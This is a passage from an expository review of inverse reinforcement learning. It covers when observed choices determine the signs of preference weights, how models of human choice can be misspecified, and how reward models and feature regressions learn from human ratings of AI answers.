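| Both sites, allowing for sampling error | −4.27 | −1.91 |

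The last row lets the log odds at each site vary anywhere within their 95% interval. The second row shows that one modest assumption can determine a weight's sign without determining its size. The weight on the flowerbed reaches zero only when each step is worth +1.10, so it would still be negative if the assumption were slightly wrong and people enjoyed walking a little.

With more weights, the analyst can use linear programming, because the conditions for a perfect fit are linear in the rewards once the action probabilities are known. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) write out these conditions for rewards that can change over time and use them to select one reward function. An analyst could also minimise and maximise each weight under the same conditions.

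When the probabilities are estimates, Shehab and colleagues replace each equation with a range. These ranges are conservative, and a usable one requires a lot of data on rare actions. With the 100 walkers at site one, the formula allows for a sampling error of 13.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is more than the 10% who crossed, so the formula gives no usable range for the logarithm of their share.

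### Fixing one action's reward

If the range is too wide, the analyst has to add information. Economists usually do this with an *anchor action*, whose reward they already know in each state. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst sets its payoff using the cost of a new engine.

The anchor removes the freedom to choose potentials. If r₀(s) is its known reward, the value of each state must satisfy

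V(s) = r₀(s) + δ × expected V(next state after the anchor) − ln P(anchor in s)

Kang proves that this equation has only one solution, from which the other rewards follow. In the driver's case, suppose the analyst knows that reaching the clinic is worth 2 by either route and that the reward for turning towards the ridge is 0. The ridge is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Since 53% of drivers take the dry road, the value of the fork is 0.9 × 1.8 − ln(0.53) = 2.25. The value of turning into the wetland is 2.25 + ln(0.47) = 1.5. The clinic contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to that value, so the reward for entering the wetland must be −0.3.

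Now suppose the analyst wrongly believes that reaching the clinic from the wetland is worth only 1. The same calculation gives 1.5 − 0.9 = +0.6 for entering the wetland. This weight has the wrong sign, but the model still predicts the drivers' turns perfectly.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang's description is fair if the goal is only to predict turns on the same map. Rawat and Rust's is more useful for interpreting the signs of the weights, because those signs can depend entirely on the anchor. An analyst can look up the price of a replacement engine, but not the value of most outcomes in moral choices.

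### Watching people in two settings

The analyst can also observe people with the same preferences in a second setting. Cao and colleagues prove that choices observed under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the rewards up to a constant. A potential-based change to the rewards that leaves choices the same in one setting usually alters them in the other.

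The fork shows how a second discount factor helps. Suppose the analyst assumes a weighted sum but doesn't know the weight on helping the patient or the weight on damage. The log odds of taking the dry road are

(δ² − δ) × w(help) − 0.3 × w(damage)

At δ = 0.9, weights of +2 on helping and −1 on damage give 0.12. Weights of −2 on helping and +0.2 on damage also give 0.12, even though both signs are reversed. This second pair would describe a driver who likes damaging the wetland but takes the longer, dry road to put off helping the patient. With either pair, 53% of drivers take the dry road. But less patient drivers, with a discount factor of 0.5, would take it 45% of the time with the first pair and 61% with the second. If the analyst sees 45%, only the first pair fits both groups.

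The analyst has to know both discount factors and be right that the two groups care about the same things. The second assumption can be partly tested, because if it is false, there may be no reward function that fits both groups. Rawat and Rust mention that Yao and colleagues (2024) identify the discount factors as well as the rewards from the behavior of experts who plan over different horizons.

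The settings must also differ enough. Cao and colleagues point out that when settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the rewards. Suppose site two had required three extra steps instead of six. With 100 walkers at each site and the same true weights, the 95% interval for the weight per step would run from about −1.30 to +0.41, compared with −0.64 to −0.26 for six steps. Unlimited data would identify the weight in either case, but 100 walkers per site would be enough to show that it is negative only with the longer detour.

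### Environments that reveal more

Choices in one environment are sometimes enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. Kim and colleagues studied softmax choosers who make a fixed number of decisions, get the same reward whenever they take the same action in the same state, and know exactly what each action leads to. Their choices identify the rewards this way if they can get from any state and action to any other, the sequence of decisions is long enough, and no whole number above one divides the length of every loop through the states.

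Suppose a walker on a chessboard moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, so that she alternates between black and white squares. Now suppose we add 5 to the reward for every move from a black square and subtract 5 from the reward for every move from a white one. If we ignore discounting, these changes cancel over any even number of moves, including any loop. If the number is odd, they change the total reward of every path from the same starting square by the same amount. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she likes or dislikes black squares.

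If we now add a bench to one black square, she can stay there for a turn and earn the extra 5 without a white square to cancel it. Paths with more time on the bench then gain more than the others, so we can tell from her choices whether the extra reward is real. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist studying what mice care about in a maze with cheese, scents and traps should give the mice a place where they can stay still.

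The result depends on people having some control over which states they reach. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which every action leads to a random state. A person may strongly prefer one state, but none of her actions makes reaching it more likely, so she chooses at random and her choices contain no information about that preference. Cao and colleagues extend the result to actions with uncertain outcomes, provided people have enough different actions to influence where they end up. They also require the analyst to know any reward people receive at the end.

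### Preferring the simplest explanation

If the analyst can't change the setting, they can, as a last resort, choose the simplest weighting that fits. Shehab and colleagues tried two versions of this idea on simulated agents in a grid of 25 squares. In one, they looked for rewards that change as few times as possible, and in the other, for rewards built from as few features as possible.

In the first test, the true rewards changed five times over 50 steps. The method found all five changes when it knew the exact policy or had 8 million recorded paths. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million paths and only 1.1 with 200,000. Small errors in the estimated probabilities allow explanations with fewer changes to fit, so too little data makes preferences look more stable than they are.

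When barriers or sticky squares were added to the grids in the second test, rewards learned from the exact policy still predicted behaviour nearly as well as the true rewards did. But this method can't determine the sign of a weight on a feature it learns itself, because multiplying both the feature and its weight by −1 leaves the reward unchanged. "Likes home" and "dislikes the opposite of home" are therefore the same solution. Shehab and colleagues aligned the learned features with the true ones before comparing the weights, which a researcher studying real people couldn't do.

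Preferring simpler weightings can also give a weight the wrong sign or hide a dislike. Two weightings fit the choices at site one using only one category: −2.20 for the flowerbed and 0 per step, or 0 for the flowerbed and +1.10 per step. They tie on the number of categories used, and a common tie-breaker, the smallest total of absolute weights, picks the second. The analyst would then report that people enjoy walking and don't care about flowers, but site two shows that they dislike both walking and trampling the flowers.

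### Which predictions survive

For many purposes, the analyst doesn't need to know which of the fitting weightings is right. The proof that shaping leaves the policy unchanged works for any β and any list of available actions, so some predictions about new situations are the same for all of them:

| What changes | Do all the fitting weightings agree? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| People choose more carefully | Yes |
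| A path closes | Yes |
| A path gets a toll whose value to people is known | Yes |
| An action leads somewhere new | Not in general |
| People become more patient | Not in general |

For example, the original and shaped rewards for the driver both predict that she would take the dry road 77% of the time if her consistency parameter rose from 1 to 10. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves a related result, that in the original environment the best policy under the logarithm-of-probability reward is also the best under the person's true reward. A robot could therefore use this reward to find the route that serves the walkers best, without knowing whether they care about flowers or exercise.

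All the weightings that fit site one also make the same predictions for some choices between new options. Where crossing two flowerbeds would save four steps, they all predict odds of 81 to 1 in favour of going round, because the log odds are exactly twice those at site one. Their predictions are the same whenever crossing saves exactly two steps per flowerbed. At any other rate, the predictions differ, as they did at site two.

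A reward that fits the observed choices can fail completely when a path is redirected. Suppose 90% of walkers turn left at site one, where the left path leads round the flowerbed and the right path leads across it. The walkers' weights on steps and flowers fit these choices, and the logarithm-of-probability reward fits them equally well. The gardeners then swap the two paths. Under the weights on steps and flowers, 90% will now turn right and still go round. The logarithm-of-probability reward is assigned to the turns themselves, −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right, so it predicts that 90% will still turn left and trample the flowers.

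Lazzati and Metelli nevertheless recommend this reward when an agent has to act in a new environment and the analyst has no further information. They show that it is the average, after rescaling, of a large bounded set of fitting rewards, which makes it a compromise between choosing one of them arbitrarily and planning for the worst. When they reversed the direction of each movement action in their simulations, the agent mostly repeated the actions it had seen the expert take, even though these now took it the opposite way. The average may be a reasonable default when a robot must act, but it isn't evidence of what the expert wanted.

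Rewards that fit the same choices can also make different predictions when a person's patience changes. If the driver's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the original rewards would predict that she takes the wetland track 55% of the time, while the shaped rewards would predict 65%. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends this analysis to *hyperbolic discounting*, which often describes people better than exponential discounting does. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + kt), so people can change their minds as a cost gets closer.

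Skalse and Abate give the example of a person for whom joining a gym is worth −1, exercising at the next step is worth −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. At k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so she joins. When it is time to exercise, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An adviser might want to infer her preferences and recommend what a more patient version of her would do. Skalse and Abate prove that her choices generally don't contain enough information for this. In nearly every environment, for any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but leads to a different recommendation when the discounting of the next step changes. An adviser who knew exactly how she discounts the future and could observe her choices indefinitely could still be unable to tell which recommendation is right.

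## Errors that come from a wrong model of the chooser

Suppose a landowner allows harmless roads 73 times in 100. If β = 1, a weight of +1 per neighbour helped fits her choices, so she seems to like helping. But a weight of −1 fits equally well if β = −1. She would then dislike helping and usually do the opposite of what she wants. Both fit because the softmax rule depends only on β × w, which is +1 in each case.

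An analyst who knows how people choose can often use data from a second setting to decide between weightings that fit the first. That would not help here, because if the landowner always does the opposite of what she wants, both descriptions will fit every decision she makes.

### Any preference fits some way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this puzzle into a general argument. They assume that behaviour has two hidden causes, a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all of a person's skills, habits and biases. They also assume that an observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation would still have to separate the planner from the reward function.

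Every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores that reward function and produces the behaviour anyway. So whatever a machine does on someone's behalf, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not solve the problem here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Suppose a landowner always allows a harmless road and always refuses one that damages three hectares. Here are five explanations:

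| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| +2 per neighbour helped, −1 per hectare damaged | Takes the best option |
| −2 per neighbour helped, +1 per hectare damaged | Takes the worst option |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of responses |
| To give exactly the responses on that list | Takes the best option |
| To avoid giving the responses on that list | Takes the worst option |

The argument has three steps:

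1. Running any planner on a reward function that fits will reproduce the landowner's behaviour. So no explanation can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. The last three explanations add only a few lines of code to that description. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

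These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well as program length would not help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the last three explanations but not the second. Other artificial explanations could also divide the complexity more evenly.

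They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the artificial ones, so favouring simpler explanations would lead to the wrong answer. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to specify how much of each price reflects preference and how much reflects bias, and the prices alone don't determine this. This is a conjecture with informal support, and the result about opposite signs does not depend on it.

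### Ruling out the opposite sign

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that preferences can be inferred, but only with *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible preference or as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. For the landowner who allows 73 harmless roads in 100, a weak assumption is enough to determine the sign of her weight on helping. If she chooses the option she values more over half the time, β is positive, so her weight on helping must be positive too.

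*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that a similar assumption works for sequences of decisions. Suppose an analyst applies the softmax rule to ordinary Bellman values and knows the discount factor and what each action leads to. If people take every action sometimes and the best one most often in every state, the best policies under the fitted reward function are also the best under the true one. Their behaviour need not otherwise follow the softmax rule, but if it doesn't, the fitted trade-offs may be wrong.

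People don't always take the best action most often. Suppose a woman accepts 20% of the cigarettes she is offered in the morning and 90% of those she is offered at parties. The fitted weights for cigarettes are −1.39 in the morning and +2.20 at parties. She may want to quit but give in at parties, or she may enjoy smoking and refuse in the morning only because she feels obliged to. Smoking with friends may also be a different outcome that she does value. The analyst has to decide which explanation is right before giving cigarettes a positive or negative weight, and can't do that from the percentages alone.

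Other evidence can help show what she wants. If she pays for a course on quitting, she probably wants to quit. But paying for a course is also behaviour, and someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted would pay for it if she did not want to quit. The analyst therefore first has to assume that people do not always act against their wishes. Given that assumption, agreement between different kinds of evidence makes it less likely that she is acting against her wishes in a particular situation.

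We may also be able to look at how the person decides. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and her opponent, Bob, is confident. If she wants money, she calls his bet because her cards favour her. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she also calls, because his confidence suggests that he will win. These aims are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. If we could read her decision procedure, we would see whether it relies on the cards or on Bob's confidence. However, we would have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is difficult when the procedure is in a brain.

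Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2019 study in which Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps, but met significant practical difficulties. People judge one another's preferences and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share normative assumptions, which researchers could try to identify. But they also cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

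### Options the person did not have

An analyst can correctly model how people choose and still be wrong about which options they had. Suppose the flowerbed at site one has a wire fence that walkers can see and the analyst can't, so all hundred walkers go round. As with landowners who all give the same answer, the fit keeps improving as the weight becomes more extreme. The analyst therefore infers an unlimited aversion to trampling flowers, when the walkers may not care about flowers at all.

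An unlimited weight should at least make the analyst suspicious. The error is harder to notice if the gardeners put the fence up on only half of the days. At a weight of −0.45 per step, walkers who don't care about flowers go around the flowerbed 29% of the time when the way across is open and every time when it is closed, or 64% of the time overall. The fitted weight on the flowerbed is then −1.5, which looks like an ordinary dislike.

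People can also miss options that are physically available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that models her as having also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

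They tested such mistakes in four simulated grids, where a person showed a robot a route that avoided lava and didn't take too long. The robot then planned its own route using the weights it had inferred. The table shows how much worse it did, on average, than a robot that knew the person's real options:

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person have chosen the best one? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
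| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | No | 2.059 |

In every row, the median loss was zero, so most mistakes did no harm. The last average depends on a few very bad cases, including one loss of 24.7. In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. For example, a person who disliked both lava and delay could take only poor routes and chose the least bad one. The robot compared that route with shorter ones that had less lava but were not available to the person. Since the person's route was the longest and had the most lava of those the robot considered, the robot gave both lava and delay positive weights.

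Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because the worst errors occurred when the robot both left out real options and included impossible ones. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. In their example, a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee can't control it well enough to avoid spilling at least three-quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes the person could have kept the cup upright, it will infer that the person wants to spill coffee.

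Their argument assumes that people always choose their best available option. An option that is best in a large set is also best in any smaller set that contains it, so a robot that leaves out some of the options will never rule out the person's true preferences, though at worst it learns nothing. If it includes options the person could not have chosen, it can rule out the true preferences and become certain of something false.

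An analyst who wants to know the sign of a weight should probably follow Jonnavittula and Losey, because no answer is better than a confident wrong one. Freedman and colleagues' averages of 0.04 and −0.04 are weak evidence for using a large set, since both are tiny compared with the variation between cases. But Jonnavittula and Losey's guarantee applies only if the analyst records the person's choice correctly. The observer who didn't know about the old railway bed also assumed too few options, but misjudged the landowner by mistaking the choice of the railway bed for a refusal of any road.

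People rarely choose options they dislike, so it is hard to learn the real choice set from their choices alone. Suppose someone can either tilt a cup or turn it over. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that at β = 5, the chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their robot instead generates alternatives by adding noise to the person's movements or simplifying them. In the coffee example, these alternatives spill more than the person did, so the robot correctly infers a preference for keeping the cup upright. However, it might infer the same preference for someone who wanted to pour out most of the coffee.

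### Temptation and false beliefs

People can also choose against their own long-term interests in predictable ways. A hyperbolic discounter may plan to avoid a doughnut and then eat it. Suppose the doughnut is worth +8 to her at once and −11 one step later, for a total of −3. When she is at the shop, with a discount rate of k = 1, she values it at 8 − 11/2 = +2.5. An analyst who ignores discounting will see her eat doughnuts and conclude that their total value to her is positive.

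*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers a person's biases and false beliefs together with her preferences. The model includes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A *naive* one doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation, so she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and stops there. A *sophisticated* one expects the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Someone may also take the longer route because she wrongly believes that a noodle shop on it is open.

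In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the longer route to the café. A model without these biases infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour suggests that she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) agreed. This result is compatible with an even split, but it shows that many people don't assume that someone prefers what she chooses most often.

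When people explained single trips in their own words, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked those explanations higher. This agreement supports the model as an account of how people judge one another, but it doesn't show that their judgements are right, because nobody in the study knew what the walker wanted.

Modelling a bias wrongly can harm reward inference more than the bias itself. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated choosers with various biases and found that wrongly assuming that they all followed the softmax rule affected the inferred rewards much more than which bias they had. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to the nearer of two rewards because she looks at most four steps ahead. Under the softmax model, her choice suggests that the farther reward isn't much better, though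 she never considered it.

### Choosers who are still learning

A newcomer may not yet know what she likes. Suppose a walker enjoys wild strawberries, with a weight of +1, but for her first 30 days she thinks they are sour and acts as if the weight were −1. At β = 1, she picks them 27% of the time during those 30 days and 73% of the time after she learns that she likes them. An analyst who pools all her choices will estimate the weight as −1 after 30 days, 0 after 60 and +0.78 after 300. The early mistakes matter less as the record grows, but the sign of the estimate is wrong or unclear for the first two months.

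In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse two kinds of learner. One is the *no-regret* learner, who may make mistakes, but whose average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn to act well from her. When there is only one state, an observer who always guesses that her latest action is the best one loses in total at most one step's reward more than she does. With several states, the observer copies her latest action in each state, and the extra loss is at most one unit per state.

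The observer can't recover how much the chooser values the actions she doesn't take. Suppose she takes the footpath every day. She loses nothing by this if the footpath is worth 1 and every other path is worth 0, or if all the paths are equally good. No method can tell from her choices which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated rewards can stay just as large however long the observer watches.

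The other learner follows the softmax rule, using reward estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. She sometimes takes worse actions, so how often she takes each action is evidence of its value. If her average error shrinks quickly enough and every action keeps a reasonable chance of being taken, the observer can recover the rewards from these frequencies with an average error that also shrinks to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a similar result for predicting her choice probabilities, with a bound that doesn't depend on how rare the rarest action is.

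This guarantee alone doesn't determine the sign of a weight. The observer has to know β and fix the sum of the rewards, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. When actions affect later states, the method recovers the total value of each action, including its later consequences, but the observer still has to work out how much each outcome contributes.

### How much error an estimate tolerates

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong weights. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors leave the inferred preferences unharmed:

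| Model the analyst assumes | Errors it tolerates if the goal is to rank all policies correctly |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | None |
| Softmax over ordinary Bellman values | A wrong β, as long as the true one is positive |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, as long as the true one is positive |

The second model tolerates many more errors if the analyst only needs to find the best policies, as long as people choose the best action more often than any other. But with a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the results of actions, none of the three models is guaranteed to find even the best policies.

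*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor can give a ranking that is far from correct. Skalse and Abate had expected otherwise in 2022. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true if the analyst is slightly wrong about what actions lead to.

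An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a landowner can pay 90 now for a drainage scheme that damages one hectare at once and earns 100 next year. Her discount factor is 0.92 and her weight on damage is −1, so the scheme is worth

−90 − 1 + 0.92 × 100 = +1

At β = 1, she accepts such schemes 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 will think the money is worth −90 + 0.90 × 100 = 0 to her. To explain why she usually accepts, the analyst has to give damage a weight of +1. This weight has the wrong sign because the cost and the discounted earnings nearly cancel, so a small error in the discount factor changes the money's estimated value by more than her dislike of damage.

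Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the choice probabilities can produce an almost opposite reward function. For example, if someone who hardly cares either way allows harmless roads 50.1% of the time, her weight is +0.004, but if she allows them 49.9% of the time, it is −0.004. A confidence interval shows that the sign is uncertain if the error comes from a small sample, but not if it comes from a wrong model.

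Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also show that a small error in the model can cause a very large error in the rewards, but their example changes people's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a further assumption, they prove that

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

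The divergence measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from people's actual ones, averaged over the situations people encounter. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. The assumption roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable will never make her switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy this assumption, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

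They tested the result on simulated choosers who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events or had not finished learning a task. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. They also collected data from ten people playing a lunar-landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers made their model more like the players' real behaviour. But each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the tests could not show whether an error in one weight would offset an error in another.

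The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they measure errors differently. In the drainage example, the analyst's discount factor is off by only 0.02, but with the landowner's true weight on damage, the analyst's model predicts that she accepts 27% of the schemes, when she accepts 73%. This is a large error by Hong and colleagues' measure, so their result allows for a large error in the weight. They also treat +0.004 and −0.004 as nearly the same weight, whereas Skalse and Abate ignore size and treat them as opposites. An analyst who wants to know whether people seek or avoid something should use Skalse and Abate's measure.

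Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in terms of the error in the discount factor, but the bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and +1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.92, the bound is 10. For comparison, predicting 50% for something that people do 99% of the time gives a divergence of only 0.64.

### Total reward or regret

Sometimes the analyst shows people two short clips of behaviour and asks which is better. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and apply the softmax rule to the totals. Another possibility is that they judge *regret*, or how much the person in the clip lost by not taking the best action at each step:

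regret = sum over all steps of (value of the best action − value of the action taken)

Here an action's value includes what follows if the person acts in the best way from then on, averaged over any luck involved.

Suppose each clip shows a walker who starts eight steps from the park gate and wants to leave. In one clip she takes three steps towards the gate, and in the other she takes three steps away from it. At −0.45 per step, both clips have a total reward of −1.35, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The first clip has no regret, but the second has a regret of 2.7, because she has wasted three steps and needs three more to get back. If people judge the clips by regret and β = 1, 94% of them will prefer the first clip.

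The two accounts also differ when luck is involved. In the earlier example, the safe road is worth −1 and the shortcut is worth −5 on average, because its bridge is closed half the time. If a clip shows the bridge open, the shortcut has a total reward of 0, more than the safe road's. But choosing the shortcut still has a regret of 4, because the driver couldn't know that the bridge would be open. The safe road has no regret, so people who judge by regret will prefer it.

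If people judge clips by regret but the analyst assumes they judge by total reward, the fitted weights can be badly misleading. The analyst can fit the answers about the walking clips perfectly by giving each step towards the gate a reward of 0 and each step away from it −0.9. This fit leaves out the walker's dislike of walking and makes walking away from the gate seem bad in itself. It also leaves out things people like. When a driver delivers medicine to a clinic by the best route, no step has any regret, so the delivery gets a reward of 0 even if the patient's recovery is worth +2. Because regret is never negative, fitting the answers this way gives no outcome a positive reward, whatever people like.

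*Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared the two accounts. It proved that unlimited answers determine a reward function equivalent to the true one if people judge regret, but not always if they judge total reward. For example, if people judge total reward and all clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change their answers, but it can change whether finishing a task quickly is worthwhile.

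They also asked people to compare clips from a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted the answers better than the total-reward model did, and the reward functions fitted with it led to better performance on the task. This is good evidence against assuming total reward by default, though it comes from one simple task in which people could work out what the vehicle should do. The regret model is harder to fit, because the analyst has to find the best policy for each trial set of weights. Instead of changing the model, an analyst could train people to answer the way it assumes.

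Regret also depends on what people believe is possible. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut will see nothing wrong with a clip in which the walker goes the long way round. An analyst who knows about the shortcut may then conclude that this person likes walking.

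## Signed weights in human ratings of AI answers

Developers of AI assistants collect huge numbers of people's choices between answers. A person asks a question, two language models answer it, and the person picks the answer she prefers. The two answers are the choice set, and the outcome categories are properties of the text, such as its length, its number of list items, how friendly it sounds and whether it refuses the request.

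Suppose people's weights are +0.4 per hundred words and −1.5 for a refusal. Answer A is 200 words longer than answer B, but it refuses part of the request and B doesn't. The value of A minus the value of B is 2 × 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.7, so at β = 1 the softmax rule predicts that 33% of people pick A. With enough comparisons, an analyst can estimate the weights from people's choices by maximum likelihood, as with the landowners.

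Developers more often train an ordinary reward model, which gives each answer a single score that replaces the weighted sum in the softmax rule. A reward model that scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.9 also predicts that 33% of people pick A. However, nobody can tell from the scores whether the refusal or something else put people off.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that is easier to interpret. The method splits a language model's internal state into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. An answer's score is a weighted sum of its active features. Another language model reads the texts that activate each feature and describes the feature. One feature, for calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.0008.

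Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four measured features to the usual score: length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the question. This improved the separation between preferred and rejected answers from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the signs of the added weights are hard to interpret, because the rest of the network also takes the text as input. If the rest of the network already rewards long answers too much, the added weight on length can be negative just to compensate.

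The weights in both of these models belong to the reward model. To estimate the raters' own weights, an analyst has to predict the raters' choices from features alone.

### One pipeline from start to finish

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, automated the whole process, including the choice of features:

1. They took 1,000 preferred answers from a data set. A language model compared each one with five others and proposed five features that set it apart.
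2. They grouped similar proposals, kept one from each group and dropped any that applied to fewer than 5% of the answers. From the rest, they selected the 50 features that most helped a second language model to predict the answers' text.
3. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10 on each feature. The researchers dropped features whose scores hardly varied.
4. They fitted a linear model of people's preferences to these scores and tested it on comparisons that they had held back.

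With 50 features, the model correctly predicted 68.1% of the held-back choices between AI answers in HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic, and 67.9% in SHP, a data set of answers written by people. A list of 14 features written by experts did about as well, with 68.9% and 65.9%.

These are the ten largest weights for the AI answers:

| Feature of the answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Includes educational content | +0.283 |
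| Has clear, distinct sections | +0.206 |
| Gives detailed explanations and examples | +0.197 |
| Conveys a polite acknowledgement | +0.187 |
| Uses parallel structure for clarity | +0.087 |
| Uses a first-person perspective | −0.079 |
| Addresses the reader directly and personally | −0.097 |
| Refers directly to external resources | −0.103 |
| Focuses on human behaviour and nationality | −0.122 |
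| Implies a misunderstanding | −0.215 |

Raters seem to like structure and detail and to dislike signs of a misunderstanding. But a language model did the scoring, so the first weight is on what that model scores as educational. The method may also miss some strong dislikes. All the proposed features come from preferred answers, so a fault that appears almost only in rejected answers might never be proposed.

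Automatic lists can also include nearly the same preference twice. For the answers written by people, "is longer and more detailed" has a weight of +0.170 and "provides minimal detail and context" has a weight of −0.172. These measure a preference for detail in opposite directions, so either weight alone understates how much raters care about detail.

### Controlling for position and model

People may favour whichever answer appears first. They may also favour answers from a better model, whose style then gets credit for its accuracy. In DSArena, where people vote between two data analyses, Sun and colleagues placed the analyses at random in positions A and B and hid the models' names until after the vote. They then fitted

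ln[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = δ + η(A's model) − η(B's model) + Σⱼ αⱼzⱼ

Here δ is the advantage of being in position A, η is the overall strength of a model, and zⱼ is the difference between the two analyses on feature j, in standard deviations. The αⱼ are the signed weights. If δ were 0.1, the analysis in position A would win about 52% of votes against an otherwise equal one.

Suppose people care only about accuracy, and a careful model beats a careless one 80% of the time. If the careful model also uses more lists, a regression without model strengths will give lists a positive weight. Adding model strengths to the regression reduces that weight to zero, because the careful model still wins 80% of the time when neither answer has a list.

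Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured how much answer position and the model matter in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare AI answers. Position made almost no difference, since answer A won 49.94% of the votes. Accounting for model strength made a large difference. One standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning before this adjustment and 11.0% higher odds after it. For average sentence length, the figure fell from 23.7% to 2.3%.

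Model strengths don't control for differences between answers by the same model. If a model uses more bold text when it knows a subject well, voters may be rewarding the knowledge. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their model rankings with seven tests of ability. Adjusting for formatting did not bring the rankings detectably closer to any of the tests, so the data don't show whether the preference for formatting is a bias or a sign of quality.

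### When a weight belongs to another feature

A feature can get a negative weight because the analyst left out a related one. For example, if people want detail and refusals tend to be short, a model with refusal as its only feature can give it a negative weight, even if people don't mind refusals as such.

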